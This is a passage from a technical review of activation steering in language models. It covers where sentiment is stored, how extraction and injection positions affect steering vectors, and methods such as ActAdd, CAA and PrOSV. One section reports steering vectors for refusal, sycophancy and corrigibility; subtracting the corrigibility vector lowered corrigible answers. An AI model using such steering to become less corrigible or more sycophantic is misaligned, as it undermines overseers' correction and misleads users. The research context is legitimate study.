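Zeroing cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the GPT-2 results are ambiguous and the swaps in the same paper are more convincing. Marks and Tegmark's patching is also a swap, and neither a sink nor general damage would explain why the answer moved towards "TRUE". The original comma experiments are convincing for the same reason, because they swapped values with the attention frozen. The other comma test replaced each comma's vector with the average comma vector, which should preserve whatever makes commas in general attract attention. More than one explanation can be true, because a token that attracts attention from many heads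 is a convenient place to store a summary.

### One sentiment direction or several

Many of these tests change only one direction at a token, so they can miss sentiment stored in other directions. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined how much of sentiment a single direction captures. They had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. Each event was written in four tones, from formal to enthusiastic, and for four audiences, including specialists and children, which made 3,536 texts. For each pair, they subtracted the negative version's vector from the positive version's in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, then averaged these differences over the training events to get a shared sentiment direction.

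On new events, the average difference for each kind of usage was closely aligned with the shared direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975. For a single pair, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the difference's squared length. Averaging can explain this gap because it cancels out what varies between events. If each difference has a quarter of its squared length along the shared direction and the rest in unrelated directions, the average over the 33 test events has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the shared direction.

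Most of the difference between a positive text and its negative counterpart therefore lies outside the shared direction. Some of that difference is wording, such as "clear" in one version and "confusing" in the other, and some depends on tone and audience. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify a new pair's tone from its difference vector 11 to 36 percentage points more often than with shuffled labels. In Llama, adding a tone component at right angles to the sentiment direction changed how the model wrote. A GPT-4o judge chose the steered text as the better match for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 150 of 152 outputs kept the sentiment the prompt asked for.

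One direction may be enough to shift text between positive and negative, and it appears to hold across tones, but it doesn't describe everything that changes with sentiment. Du and colleagues tested only for tone and audience after removing the shared direction, so their experiments don't show whether the model could still distinguish positive from negative without it. Pythia-2.8b still classified 62% of reviews correctly after its sentiment direction was removed, which suggests that other directions also matter for making that distinction.

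The shared direction accounted for 19% to 30% of the squared length at the last token, compared with 17% to 19% in the average over all tokens. The last token is probably a full stop, since the example texts end in full stops. Its vector contains somewhat less of the variation in wording, which makes it a good place to look for sentiment, but most of the difference there still lies in other directions.

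### What to check before relying on commas

Before using commas or full stops in a new model, a researcher should check how its tokeniser splits the text. Some tokenisers merge a full stop with the following line break, and the merged token may behave differently from a plain full stop. The researcher should also exclude the prompt's last token from the comparison, because it will look important whichever token it is.

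The most useful test is to swap the comma vectors between favourable and unfavourable texts and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The test should cover each layer separately, since the effect in DeepSeek appeared at only one. Comparing swaps of the whole vector with swaps of only its component along the sentiment direction will show whether that direction misses much. Repeating the swaps at other neutral words will show whether the effect is specific to commas.

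The test texts should resemble those the researcher plans to work on, because the role of full stops can vary with the text. LLaMA-2-70B represented a statement's truth at the full stop for one kind of sentence but not for another, and in Pythia the full stops mattered more when irrelevant text separated them from the answer. It is best not to fine-tune the model just for the test, because fine-tuning may create or remove the summaries.

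If swapping the commas has no effect, the model may keep a second copy of the sentiment at nearby words. The test should therefore also swap those words, both alone and together with the commas. Another possibility is that the model gathers sentiment elsewhere, such as at a line break or at the word "Sentiment" in the prompt, so the test should cover those tokens too.

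## Choosing the position from which to take a steering vector

Patching shows where a model picks up sentiment in an ordinary run. A steering vector comes from other runs, so the experimenter has to choose an extraction position as well as an injection position. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, give the two positions separate indices. For $M$ contrast pairs of a positive text $x_m^+$ and a negative text $x_m^-$, the difference in means at layer $\ell$ and extraction position $p$ is

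$$r_p^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(h_p^{(\ell)}(x_m^+) - h_p^{(\ell)}(x_m^-)\Big),$$

and steering adds it at injection position $q$:

$$h_q^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_q^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, r_p^{(\ell)}.$$

### What the difference contains at each token

The sentences "The film was slow but wonderful." and "The film was slow but dreadful." share their first five tokens, so the difference between their activations is exactly zero at those positions. At the sixth token, before the first layer, the difference is one word's embedding minus the other's, and it would be the same in any sentence. Later layers add context, but the vector still mostly reflects the sentiment of the word, along with anything else that distinguishes "wonderful" from "dreadful".

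Both texts have the same token at the full stop, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels the embeddings and leaves only what attention brought there from earlier tokens. This can include the sentiment of the whole sentence and a copy of the adjective's sentiment. It also includes any difference in the model's predictions of what comes next, since a favourable sentence makes other favourable words more likely.

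Negation can separate the sentence from the word. Let the positive texts be "Everybody found the slow film wonderful." and "Nobody found the slow film dreadful.", and swap the adjectives for the negative texts. Using initials for the opening word and the adjective, the difference in means at any token is

$$r = \tfrac12\big[h(E,w) + h(N,d) - h(E,d) - h(N,w)\big].$$

If $h$ is the sum of one part that depends only on the opening word and another that depends only on the adjective, both parts cancel and $r$ is zero. A nonzero $r$ must therefore come from the model combining the two words.

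### The adjective, the end of the text or an average

The adjective is a sensible position to use for changing how a model reads a word. It is easy to locate and gives a strong contrast, and the direction that Tigges and colleagues took from adjectives also affected how Pythia classified real review phrases. The last token of the text is a better starting point for changing how a model reads the sentiment of a whole sentence, provided all the texts end in the same token.

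An average over all $T$ tokens of equally long texts gives

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r_i.$$

For the seven-token film reviews, the average is $(r_6 + r_7)/7$, a short vector that mixes the adjective's sentiment with whatever the full stop holds. A larger $\alpha$ makes up for the vector's length but doesn't separate the two components. Averaging makes more sense for a property that shows in most of the tokens, such as the language of a text, than for the sentiment of a short review, which may depend on one word. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that vectors representing a language work better when taken from averages than from last tokens, and attributes the difference to the last token's sensitivity to punctuation.

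Averaging also allows a researcher to work without negative examples, but the plain average of the positive ones is a poor steering vector. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each token's vector as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i,$$

where $f$ represents the wanted property, $b$ is an offset that all the model's vectors share, and $v_i$ is everything else. Averaging many tokens removes most of $v_i$ but leaves $b$, which is large. Mean-centring subtracts the average over a sample of general text, which is approximately $b$. Without this step, the vectors that Jorgensen and colleagues computed from fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL all pointed most strongly to the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With it, the top words included "enchanted", "interstellar" and "victorious".

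A difference in means between positive and negative texts cancels $b$ automatically. When matched negatives are unavailable, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the mean $\mu$ of the full dataset instead. If a share $s$ of that dataset is positive, then

$$\mu_+ - \mu = \mu_+ - \big(s\mu_+ + (1-s)\mu_-\big) = (1-s)(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

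so the direction is the same and only the length changes. This holds when the rest of the dataset would have served as the negative examples. If the general text also differs from the positive examples in topic or style, those differences stay in the vector.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that mean-centring helps steer the sentiment of a model's output. They had GPT-2 small continue toxic comments while they steered it with the average vector of "loving" texts written by GPT-3.5. The mean-centred vector made the continuations more positive and less toxic than did the uncentred average or a vector from the single pair "Love" and "Hate". The choice of texts also mattered, since a centred vector from non-toxic comments made the continuations less toxic but not much more positive.

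### The answer letter in Contrastive Activation Addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took their vectors from the letter of a multiple-choice answer. They applied the method to seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself). It works as follows:

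1. Write a question with two options, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour and the other its opposite. One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.
2. Make two copies of the question. End one with the letter of the option that shows the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter, so that the copies differ in a single token.
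3. Run both copies and subtract the residual stream at the second letter from that at the first, at one layer. Average the result over hundreds of questions.
4. Rescale the vectors so that all behaviours have vectors of the same length.
5. Give the model a new prompt and add the vector, times a chosen multiplier, at every token after the prompt.

The two answers to each question have different letters whatever the behaviour, so each letter needs to mark the behaviour in half of the questions. If A marks it in a share $s$ of the questions, and $a$ and $b$ are the parts of the vectors that depend only on the letter, then the average difference between the vectors contains the term $(2s-1)(a-b)$. This term is zero when $s$ is 0.5, but a fifth of $a-b$ when $s$ is 0.6.

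The letter can represent the behaviour because the model has already read the option it stands for. Panickssery and colleagues projected the activation vectors at the letters onto two dimensions. The vectors separated by letter, but by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the network. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly at layer 10. A steering vector taken from a lower layer may therefore contain little of the behaviour.

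In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had a smaller effect. Adding it lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. These figures may be slightly too favourable, because the experimenters chose the layer using the same 50 questions per behaviour that they used for the results. The vectors also changed answers to open-ended questions, as rated by GPT-4, but large multipliers made the text worse.

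For sentiment, the method can target either the input or the output. If the options describe a review as favourable or unfavourable, the vector contrasts judgements of the input. If they are a cheerful and a gloomy reply to the same message, it contrasts two kinds of output.

### The last token before an answer

When a prompt ends in "Review Sentiment:", the model must represent the review's sentiment at the last token to predict the next word. This makes the last token a useful place to take a vector for input sentiment, but the vector also captures the difference between the words "Positive" and "Negative", one of which the model is about to output. Steering with it may make one of those words more likely without changing how the model represents the review's sentiment.

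Gao and colleagues found this problem with multiple-choice letters. They used NormBank, a collection of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They computed the vectors at the last token before the answer, always labelling these options A, B and C, and then reassigned the letters while keeping the vectors fixed. With the original letters, steering shifted the score towards the target answer by 4.63. With the letters reassigned, it still shifted the score towards the target's old letter by 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards the target's meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

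A component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Taking the vector from the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, reduced that effect from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale, with the injection position unchanged. This drop alone does not show that the scenario vector changed the model's judgement. On another collection, Social Chemistry 101, the effects of vectors taken before the answer depended mostly on the options' meaning rather than their letters.

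A researcher can run the same check on sentiment. She computes the vector from prompts with "Positive" and "Negative" as the answers, then tests it on prompts that ask for "1" or "2", where "1" means favourable in half the prompts and "2" does in the rest. If the vector represents sentiment, it should shift the model's answer towards the same meaning in both halves, even though the number for that meaning changes.

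Output sentiment calls for a different prompt, one that tells the model what tone to use. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared source texts and extraction positions while keeping the method of injection the same. Their 20 targets included happy, sad and angry replies, as well as refusals, nonsense and mentions of things such as coffee. A reply counted as a success if a separate language model judged that it showed the target and was readable. The table gives the success rate averaged over Llama, Qwen and Gemma models:

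| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and reply | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Reply only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best steering vectors came from the last token of a prompt the model had not yet answered. At that token, the model has processed the instruction and is about to carry it out. At the end of a finished reply, the text shows the tone, but the model has no more text to generate in it. Averaging over a reply's tokens works better when the instruction is present, probably because at many of those tokens the model is about to continue in the requested tone. When Ye and colleagues removed the direction they had found at the end of unanswered prompts from these averages, steering success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

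The scores in the table are the best over a range of layers and strengths, but the ranking also held when the experimenters chose these settings on separate questions. With those settings, the last prompt token scored 0.20 to 0.29 higher than the reply-only average. The evidence is weaker for emotional tone because the four emotional targets contribute only a seventh of the overall score. The experimenters added the vectors only while the model was writing, so some of the last token's advantage may come from its similarity to the positions where the vectors were added.

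The state at the end of such a prompt also reflects the question and the chat format. Ye and colleagues removed these influences by subtracting the state at the end of a second prompt, which had the same question and reply opening but no instruction or examples of the target. Compared with subtracting ordinary negative examples, this raised the success of averaged vectors from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen. As with the full stop in the two film reviews, the extraction token is the same in both prompts, so the difference can come only from context. For texts without such a counterpart, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) matches each positive token's vector to the most similar negative one before subtracting.

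### Reading and steering favour different directions

Even at a well-chosen token, the best direction for reading sentiment may not be the best for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions ranging from that of their probe, which corrects for spread, to the plain difference in means, again using sentiment and truthfulness in their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For sentiment, they took the directions from the last token of Yelp reviews, cut to 120 words. Each steering prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and they added the vector at the last token. They measured the effect as the change in the odds of eight positive next words against eight negative ones.

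Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so all directions were compared at strengths that produced the same side effect. The side effect was measured as the average KL divergence (a measure of how much a probability distribution changes) between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was. Repeating the test at ten layers gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. One reason is that such directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means, so most of the push was in other directions.

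How far sentiment looked like an exception depended on where the directions were taken. When Sadeghi and Becker took them from the end of a full review and injected them at the end of a different prompt, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two was 27% to 56% more effective. When they recomputed the directions at the steered token itself, the direction with the correction that had suited probing dropped to between 22% and 54% of the effect of the difference in means. The advantage of the in-between direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

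They also tested a third concept, whether the model could correctly answer a factual question. The two uses differed less for this concept, and the probe direction was 73% to 100% as effective as the difference in means at making the model abstain on uncertain errors. Separately, they used linear maps to transfer directions from one model to another. After the transfer, probes for sentiment and truthfulness kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while the difference in means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect.

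### When extraction and injection positions do not match

Activations at a noun, a full stop and the last token of a prompt have different averages and vary along different directions. A steering vector made by averaging only positive examples includes the average offset of the position it was taken from, which may not suit the position where it is added. Subtracting the average of negative examples from the same position removes this offset but not the difference in variation. Activations may vary widely along a direction at an adjective but hardly at all along it at a full stop, so steering along that direction at the full stop can produce a state that no ordinary text would.

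Recomputing the sentiment vectors as the difference in means at the steered token made them about 70% more effective in Llama and 15% more effective in Gemma, but 20% less effective in Qwen, when results are scaled to the same side effect. This is a rough calculation based on Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, where the steering effect grew roughly with the square root of the side effect. The recomputed vectors also came from 24 words of each review instead of 120, so the comparison does not isolate position. Steering can still work when the vector is taken from different positions than the one where it is added. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged over all tokens, added the result only at the final one, and still changed the sentiment of the text.

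An example in two dimensions, with invented numbers, shows what can go wrong. Let the first number represent the sentiment of the word and the second that of the sentence:

| Extraction position | Positive average | Negative average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (6, 2) |
| Full stop | (6, 7) | (4, 3) | (2, 4) |

The two differences are 45 degrees apart. When the adjective's vector is used as a probe, the adjective's two averages score 20 and −20, so a cut-off at zero separates them. The full stop's two averages score 50 and 30, so the same cut-off would label both positive. Steering at the full stop with that position's own vector, (2, 4), moves the negative average to (6, 7), which is the positive average. Steering there with the adjective's vector, (6, 2), moves it to (10, 5), which is halfway to the positive average in sentence sentiment and far beyond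 either average in word sentiment.

How much each vector changes the output depends on how later layers use the altered state. Suppose a unit step in the two dimensions raises the logit difference between "Positive" and "Negative" by 1.0 and 0.1 at the adjective, and by 0.2 and 1.0 at the full stop. With both vectors scaled to length one, the effects are:

| Vector taken from | Added at the adjective | Added at the full stop |
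|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Full stop | 0.54 | 0.98 |

Neither vector is better everywhere. The best extraction position depends on the injection position, and a probe's accuracy would not reveal this.

### Choosing on held-out data

In a real model, the researcher does not know these sensitivities, so she has to measure the effects. As with probes, she computes the candidate vectors on the training set. She then fixes the injection position and tries each vector at several layers and strengths on the selection set. This set should include sentences in which a word's sentiment differs from the sentence's, such as "Nobody found the slow film wonderful." Otherwise, a vector that changes only word sentiment can look good. Finally, she measures the effect of the best combination on the test set and compares it with that of a random vector of the same length.

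The comparison also needs to account for side effects. Suppose that, at equal strength, the full stop's vector changes predictions on neutral text four times as much as the adjective's. At low strengths, this side effect grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength of the full stop's vector makes the two side effects equal. This also reduces its effect at the full stop from 0.98 to 0.49, which removes its advantage over the adjective's vector.

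The last token is the usual choice, but other positions are worth trying too. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tested 512 concepts and found that the choice of extraction token can greatly affect steering, so it uses attention to select a token separately in each layer. It also helps to print the token at each index. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), fixed indices often landed on padding or an end-of-text marker, and the experimenters switched to the closing parenthesis after the answer letter.

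The measure of success has to match the kind of sentiment a researcher wants to change. For input sentiment, she can use the model's judgement of a review, with the answer labels varied. For output sentiment, she needs to rate text that the model writes, because multiple-choice results can mislead. When Gao and colleagues retested the published Contrastive Activation Addition vectors, the refusal vector strongly shifted the choice between A and B but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector made free text more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score.

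## Adding the vector at an early or a late position in the prompt

The effect of adding a steering vector to a prompt token depends on the layer, the vector's strength and the words between that token and the end of the prompt. The last token's state produces the next word, so a vector added there acts on the prediction directly. A vector added at the first token must pass through attention and may then be too weak to matter, but the first token also has the most routes to the rest of the text. The claim that early injection fails and late injection works therefore needs testing.

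### How an added vector spreads

Adding $\alpha r$ to the residual stream of token $i$ just before layer $\ell$ at first changes only that one vector. The addition stays in token $i$'s residual stream up to the top layer, although later layers may partly cancel it. It reaches a later token $j$ only if an attention head at $j$ attends to token $i$ or to another token that the change has already reached, and it never reaches the tokens before $i$.

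Attention doesn't read the residual stream at its full length. Each layer first normalises the vector, which means rescaling it to a standard length. If $N$ stands for this step and the attention weights stay fixed, the output of a head at $j$ in layer $\ell$ changes by

$$\Delta o_j = a_{ji}\, W_V\big[N(h_i + \alpha r) - N(h_i)\big].$$

Token $j$ therefore receives $r$ only after the head's matrices have transformed it, and some heads may turn it into something unrelated to sentiment. Adding $r$ also changes the key of token $i$, so the weight $a_{ji}$ can rise or fall.

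The later the layer at which a vector is added at "The", the fewer routes it has to the full stop. In a 32-layer model, there are 2,324,784 routes for a vector added before the first layer, 54,264 for one added with 16 layers left, and one for a vector added before the last layer.

After the last attention layer, none remain. If $\tilde h_j$ is the state of token $j$ at that point and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the rest of the computation is

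$$\text{logits}_j = W_U\, N\big(\tilde h_j + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h_j)\big).$$

After the network has computed the last keys and values, every remaining step acts on one token at a time. A vector added to "The" at this point changes only the prediction of the word after "The", which the software ignores because the prompt already contains "film". The KV cache doesn't change either, so the model writes what it would have written without steering. At the last prompt token, the same addition changes the prediction of the first word the model writes, and it affects later words only if that first word turns out different.

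In the top layers, adding a vector will have a larger effect at the last token than at earlier ones, whatever the vector represents. Researchers therefore also have to test lower layers to learn anything about position.

### Why more strength soon stops helping

If an early vector arrives too weakly, a larger $\alpha$ seems the obvious remedy. But normalisation limits what it can achieve. Suppose the state at a token has a length of 100 and the added vector is at right angles to it. After normalisation, the share of the state along the added direction is

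$$s = \frac{\alpha\|r\|}{\sqrt{\|h_i\|^2 + \alpha^2\|r\|^2}},$$

where a share of 1 means that the state points entirely along that direction. The share along the original state falls at the same time:

| Length of the addition | Share along the added direction | Share along the original state |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
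| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.01 |

Raising the length from 100 to 1,000 increases the added direction's share by only 0.29, and raising it to 10,000 adds about 0.005 more. At a length of 1,000, a small increase in length raises the share about a thousandth as much as the same increase near zero.

The influence of a single early token through any one head therefore has a ceiling. A normalised vector with $d$ entries has a length of about $\sqrt d$, leaving out the learned scaling, so with fixed attention weights

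$$\|\Delta o_j\| \;\le\; 2\,a_{ji}\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt d,$$

however large $\alpha$ is. If the head gives the steered token 2% of its attention, the later token receives at most 2% of the largest possible change in a value vector. Several heads and layers can add to the effect, but each has its own limit.

A large addition also makes later layers change the direction of the steered token's state much less. If a layer adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to a state of length 100, the state turns by about 11 degrees. If steering has increased the state's length to about 1,000, the same vector turns it by only about one degree. Later tokens then receive nearly the same content from the steered token at every layer, and very little information about the word it stands for.

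The model predicts the next word from the activation at the last prompt token. If a steering vector added there is much larger than the original activation, almost nothing but the vector remains after the final normalisation, and the next word hardly depends on the prompt. A vector at this position can therefore have a strong effect at moderate strength, but it can also make the model's answer unusable more easily than a vector at one early token.

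GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, still wrote fairly readable text when an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, multiplied by 2,000, was added at the start of the prompt before layer 20. A vector made from two sentences about weddings produced broken text at the same layer with a multiplier of only 100. One possible reason is that the vectors cover different numbers of tokens. The anger vector covers only a word or so of a prompt about a dead dog and a refused raise, leaving most of the prompt intact. The wedding vector covers about six of the eight words in "I went up to my friend and said", so saturating those positions removes most of the prompt's meaning.

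### Later words that contradict an early vector

The invented attention head from the first section shows how later words can outweigh an early vector. Suppose the head at the full stop in "The film was slow but dreadful." gives 49% of its attention to "dreadful", 18% to "slow" and about 7% to each of the other five tokens. If the sentiment values are −2 for "dreadful", −1 for "slow" and 0 for the rest, the head adds −1.16 along the sentiment direction.

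Suppose that a token saturated with a positive vector has a value of +3. Steering "The" adds 0.20, which raises the total to −0.96, and a stronger vector can't raise it further while the attention weights stay the same. Steering all five neutral tokens raises the total to about −0.17. Steering "dreadful" raises it to +1.29, because that token gets the most attention and the vector replaces the value that was making the total negative.

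The result changes if the vector also makes "The" attract more attention. If its attention score rises from 0 to 2, the same as that of "dreadful", it gets 34% of the weight and the total becomes +0.22. Adding the vector at the early token then reverses the sign of the total. Whether this happens depends on the steered token's key, which the experimenter normally doesn't control.

This example covers only one head at one layer. In a real model, the vector at "The" can also change the states at "slow" and "dreadful" before the full stop attends to them. A vector at the full stop cannot change how the model processes those words, because they come earlier in the prompt. Only an early injection can therefore alter the processing of every word in the review with a change at a single token, but its effect may be weak.

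The first token often serves as an attention sink. A steering vector added there could have a large effect by passing information to the heads that attend to it, or it could disrupt heads that normally have nothing to add. Results from the first token may therefore not apply to the second or third.

### Activation Addition steers from the front

The clearest evidence against the claim that early injection fails comes from a method that always adds its vector at the start. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition, or ActAdd, which needs only one pair of contrasting prompts. It works as follows:

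1. Choose two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one on the right until they have the same number of tokens.
2. Run both through the model and save the residual stream at every token just before layer $\ell$.
3. Subtract the second set of states from the first, token by token. This gives a short sequence of vectors, one per token.
4. Multiply the sequence by an injection coefficient $c$.
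5. Run the user's prompt up to layer $\ell$, add the sequence to its tokens from position $a$ onwards, and let the model continue.

The alignment parameter $a$ sets where in the prompt the vectors are added. Turner and colleagues kept it at 1, so the first difference vector is added to the first token. In GPT-2-XL this token is the fixed marker at the start of every text, where the difference is zero. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector therefore directly changes the activations at only the first word or two the user wrote.

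Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." This is the most striking of three attempts, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

The test on film reviews is more informative. Meta's OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion) had to continue IMDB reviews with the opposite sentiment, and a separate classifier judged the continuations. Each test used 1,000 reviews. Disfluency is the perplexity another language model assigned to the continuation, and higher values mean less natural text.

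| Model and change in sentiment | Success without steering | Success with ActAdd | Disfluency without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 8.95 / 24.2 |
| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.38 / 20.95 |
| LLaMA-3, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 / 8.6 |
| LLaMA-3, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.09 / 15.2 |

Success rose by 12 to 26 percentage points here, so an early vector can evidently affect the continuation even when the rest of the review contradicts it. But in two of the four tests the steered model still failed most of the time (more than 70% in one and more than 50% in the other), and the text became 1.5 to 2.7 times as disfluent. The continuations also became less similar to the reviews, so some of the apparent success may come from a change of subject. In LLaMA-3, similarity fell from 0.426 to 0.275 when the target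 was positive.

The method also changed the topic of a text. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. The vector worked when added before the first layer, became more effective up to layer 6, and then became less effective. The decline may occur because fewer attention layers remain to carry the vector's effect to later positions. However, the experimenters also computed a new vector at each layer, so the results don't isolate that cause.

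ActAdd has a different effect from adding a word to the front of the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared the two by measuring perplexity on ordinary sentences, as a ratio to the unmodified model's. On sentences about weddings, the vector lowered perplexity to 0.875 and the word "weddings" lowered it to 0.890. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged at 0.994, while the word raised it to 1.132. In another test, adding only the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 barely made the completions angrier, whereas using the states from layer 20 had a strong effect. So the vector carries something that the model computed in its lower layers.

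Thiergart, one of the team, also compared positions. She added the vector for "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" to GPT-2-XL before layer 20, at four times its original strength. The completions contained an average of 0.70 wedding-related words when she added the vector at the front of the prompt, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the back.

Adding the vector at the back of the prompt worked better, but adding it at the front still had 80% as much effect. The comparison used one topic vector at one layer, without margins of error. Layer 20 is also well above the layer where the other wedding vector worked best when added at the front, so the gap might be smaller at lower layers. The vector also covers several tokens, so the three placements may have overlapped if the prompt was short.

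### Steering several prompt tokens at once

Many experiments steer the whole prompt, which makes the number of steered tokens matter as well as their position. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, compared four choices of tokens in two chat models. They used 100 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can make a model bring a given concept into its answers. The vectors were differences in means from the last prompt token. For each choice, the experimenters looked for the smallest strength at which most outputs started to become incoherent:

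| Steered tokens | Gemma-2B-IT | LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

These figures are the strengths at which the output breaks, so the largest usable strengths are somewhat lower. The experimenters found these round numbers by trial.

Steering only the last prompt token leaves the text coherent at a strength of 50 in Gemma and 80 in LLaMA, whereas steering all prompt tokens makes it incoherent at 5. The earlier tokens must therefore contribute to the breakdown, though each may have only a small effect. This is good evidence that changes at earlier tokens reach the output, but it doesn't show that those changes can steer the output usefully.

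In this experiment, steering every output token (up to 32) broke the text at the same strength as steering only the last prompt token, so the breaking point doesn't depend simply on the number of steered tokens. The limits may match because each steered state directly produces a prediction in both cases. By contrast, steering the prompt changes many of the states that the model processes before it generates any output.

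The figures also show that comparing whole-prompt and last-token steering at equal strength can mislead, because the choice of strength can make either look better. At a strength of 5, whole-prompt steering is at the limit beyond which the text breaks down, while last-token steering is at a tenth of its limit or less. A strength of 50 is well past the whole-prompt limit. Gao, Zhang and colleagues did not steer the first token alone, so their comparison doesn't show whether early or late positions work better.

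Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compared steering at the start and the end of the prompt in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. They proposed the Prompt-Only Steering Vector (PrOSV), which changes a few tokens at the start, the end or both. They trained each vector and its strength together by gradient descent on 72 examples of responses that showed the concept, and tested ten AxBench concepts for each model.

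A language model gave each response a concept score from 0 to 2. It also scored fluency and how well the response followed the instruction, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of all three. The table gives the concept score followed by the overall score:

| Steered tokens | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.85 / 0.73 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
| Last four | 0.83 / 0.69 | 1.03 / 0.77 | 1.24 / 1.08 |
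| First two and last two | 0.82 / 0.70 | 1.14 / 0.92 | 1.33 / 1.16 |
| Whole prompt | 1.12 / 0.54 | 1.41 / 0.71 | 1.58 / 0.88 |
| Whole prompt and output | 0.97 / 0.65 | 1.17 / 0.86 | 1.27 / 0.93 |

Adding the vector to the last tokens of the prompt gave a higher concept score than adding it to the first tokens in all nine comparisons, which covered two, four and eight tokens in each of the three models. Adding it to the first tokens gave 75% to 96% of the score for the last tokens. The last tokens also gave a higher overall score in seven of the nine comparisons. But in Gemma2-9B, the overall score was 0.78 for the first two tokens and 0.71 for the last two.

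Adding the vector to four tokens, split between the start and end of the prompt, gave the best overall score in all three models. Adding it to the first eight tokens gave slightly lower concept scores than adding it to the first two, again in all three models. This suggests that the start and end of the prompt contribute differently, and that the benefit doesn't come from the number of tokens alone.

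The results measure how well training can do at each position, so they don't show where a given vector works best. Every row has its own vectors, and Bao and colleagues found that vectors for the whole sequence and for a few prompt tokens favour different directions. The best concept and overall scores were also chosen separately from a search over training settings. The prompts were short, averaging 13 to 21 tokens, so even the first token was not far from the answer.

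Distance seems to matter more in longer prompts. Bao and colleagues compared adding vectors to only four prompt tokens with adding them to every prompt and output token, using maths questions with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. In one version of the training, the four-token vectors had a lower overall score in Gemma2-2B (0.36 against 0.66) and Gemma2-9B (0.49 against 0.64), as one would expect if later tokens attended less to the steered ones. But in Qwen2.5-32B the four-token vectors scored higher (1.04 against 0.75), partly because steering every token damaged the text.

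Prompt-only vectors also hurt the models' accuracy on those questions less. Without steering, the three models' accuracy ranged from 79% to 97%. Steering every token cut it to between 7% and 11%, while PrOSV cut it to between 50% and 78%.

### Correctness could be read but not steered

Sometimes changing the position doesn't help. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched for a vector that would make a model reason correctly. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, the player can reach 425 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75, but multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end. The model writes out every step and can go back to an earlier one.

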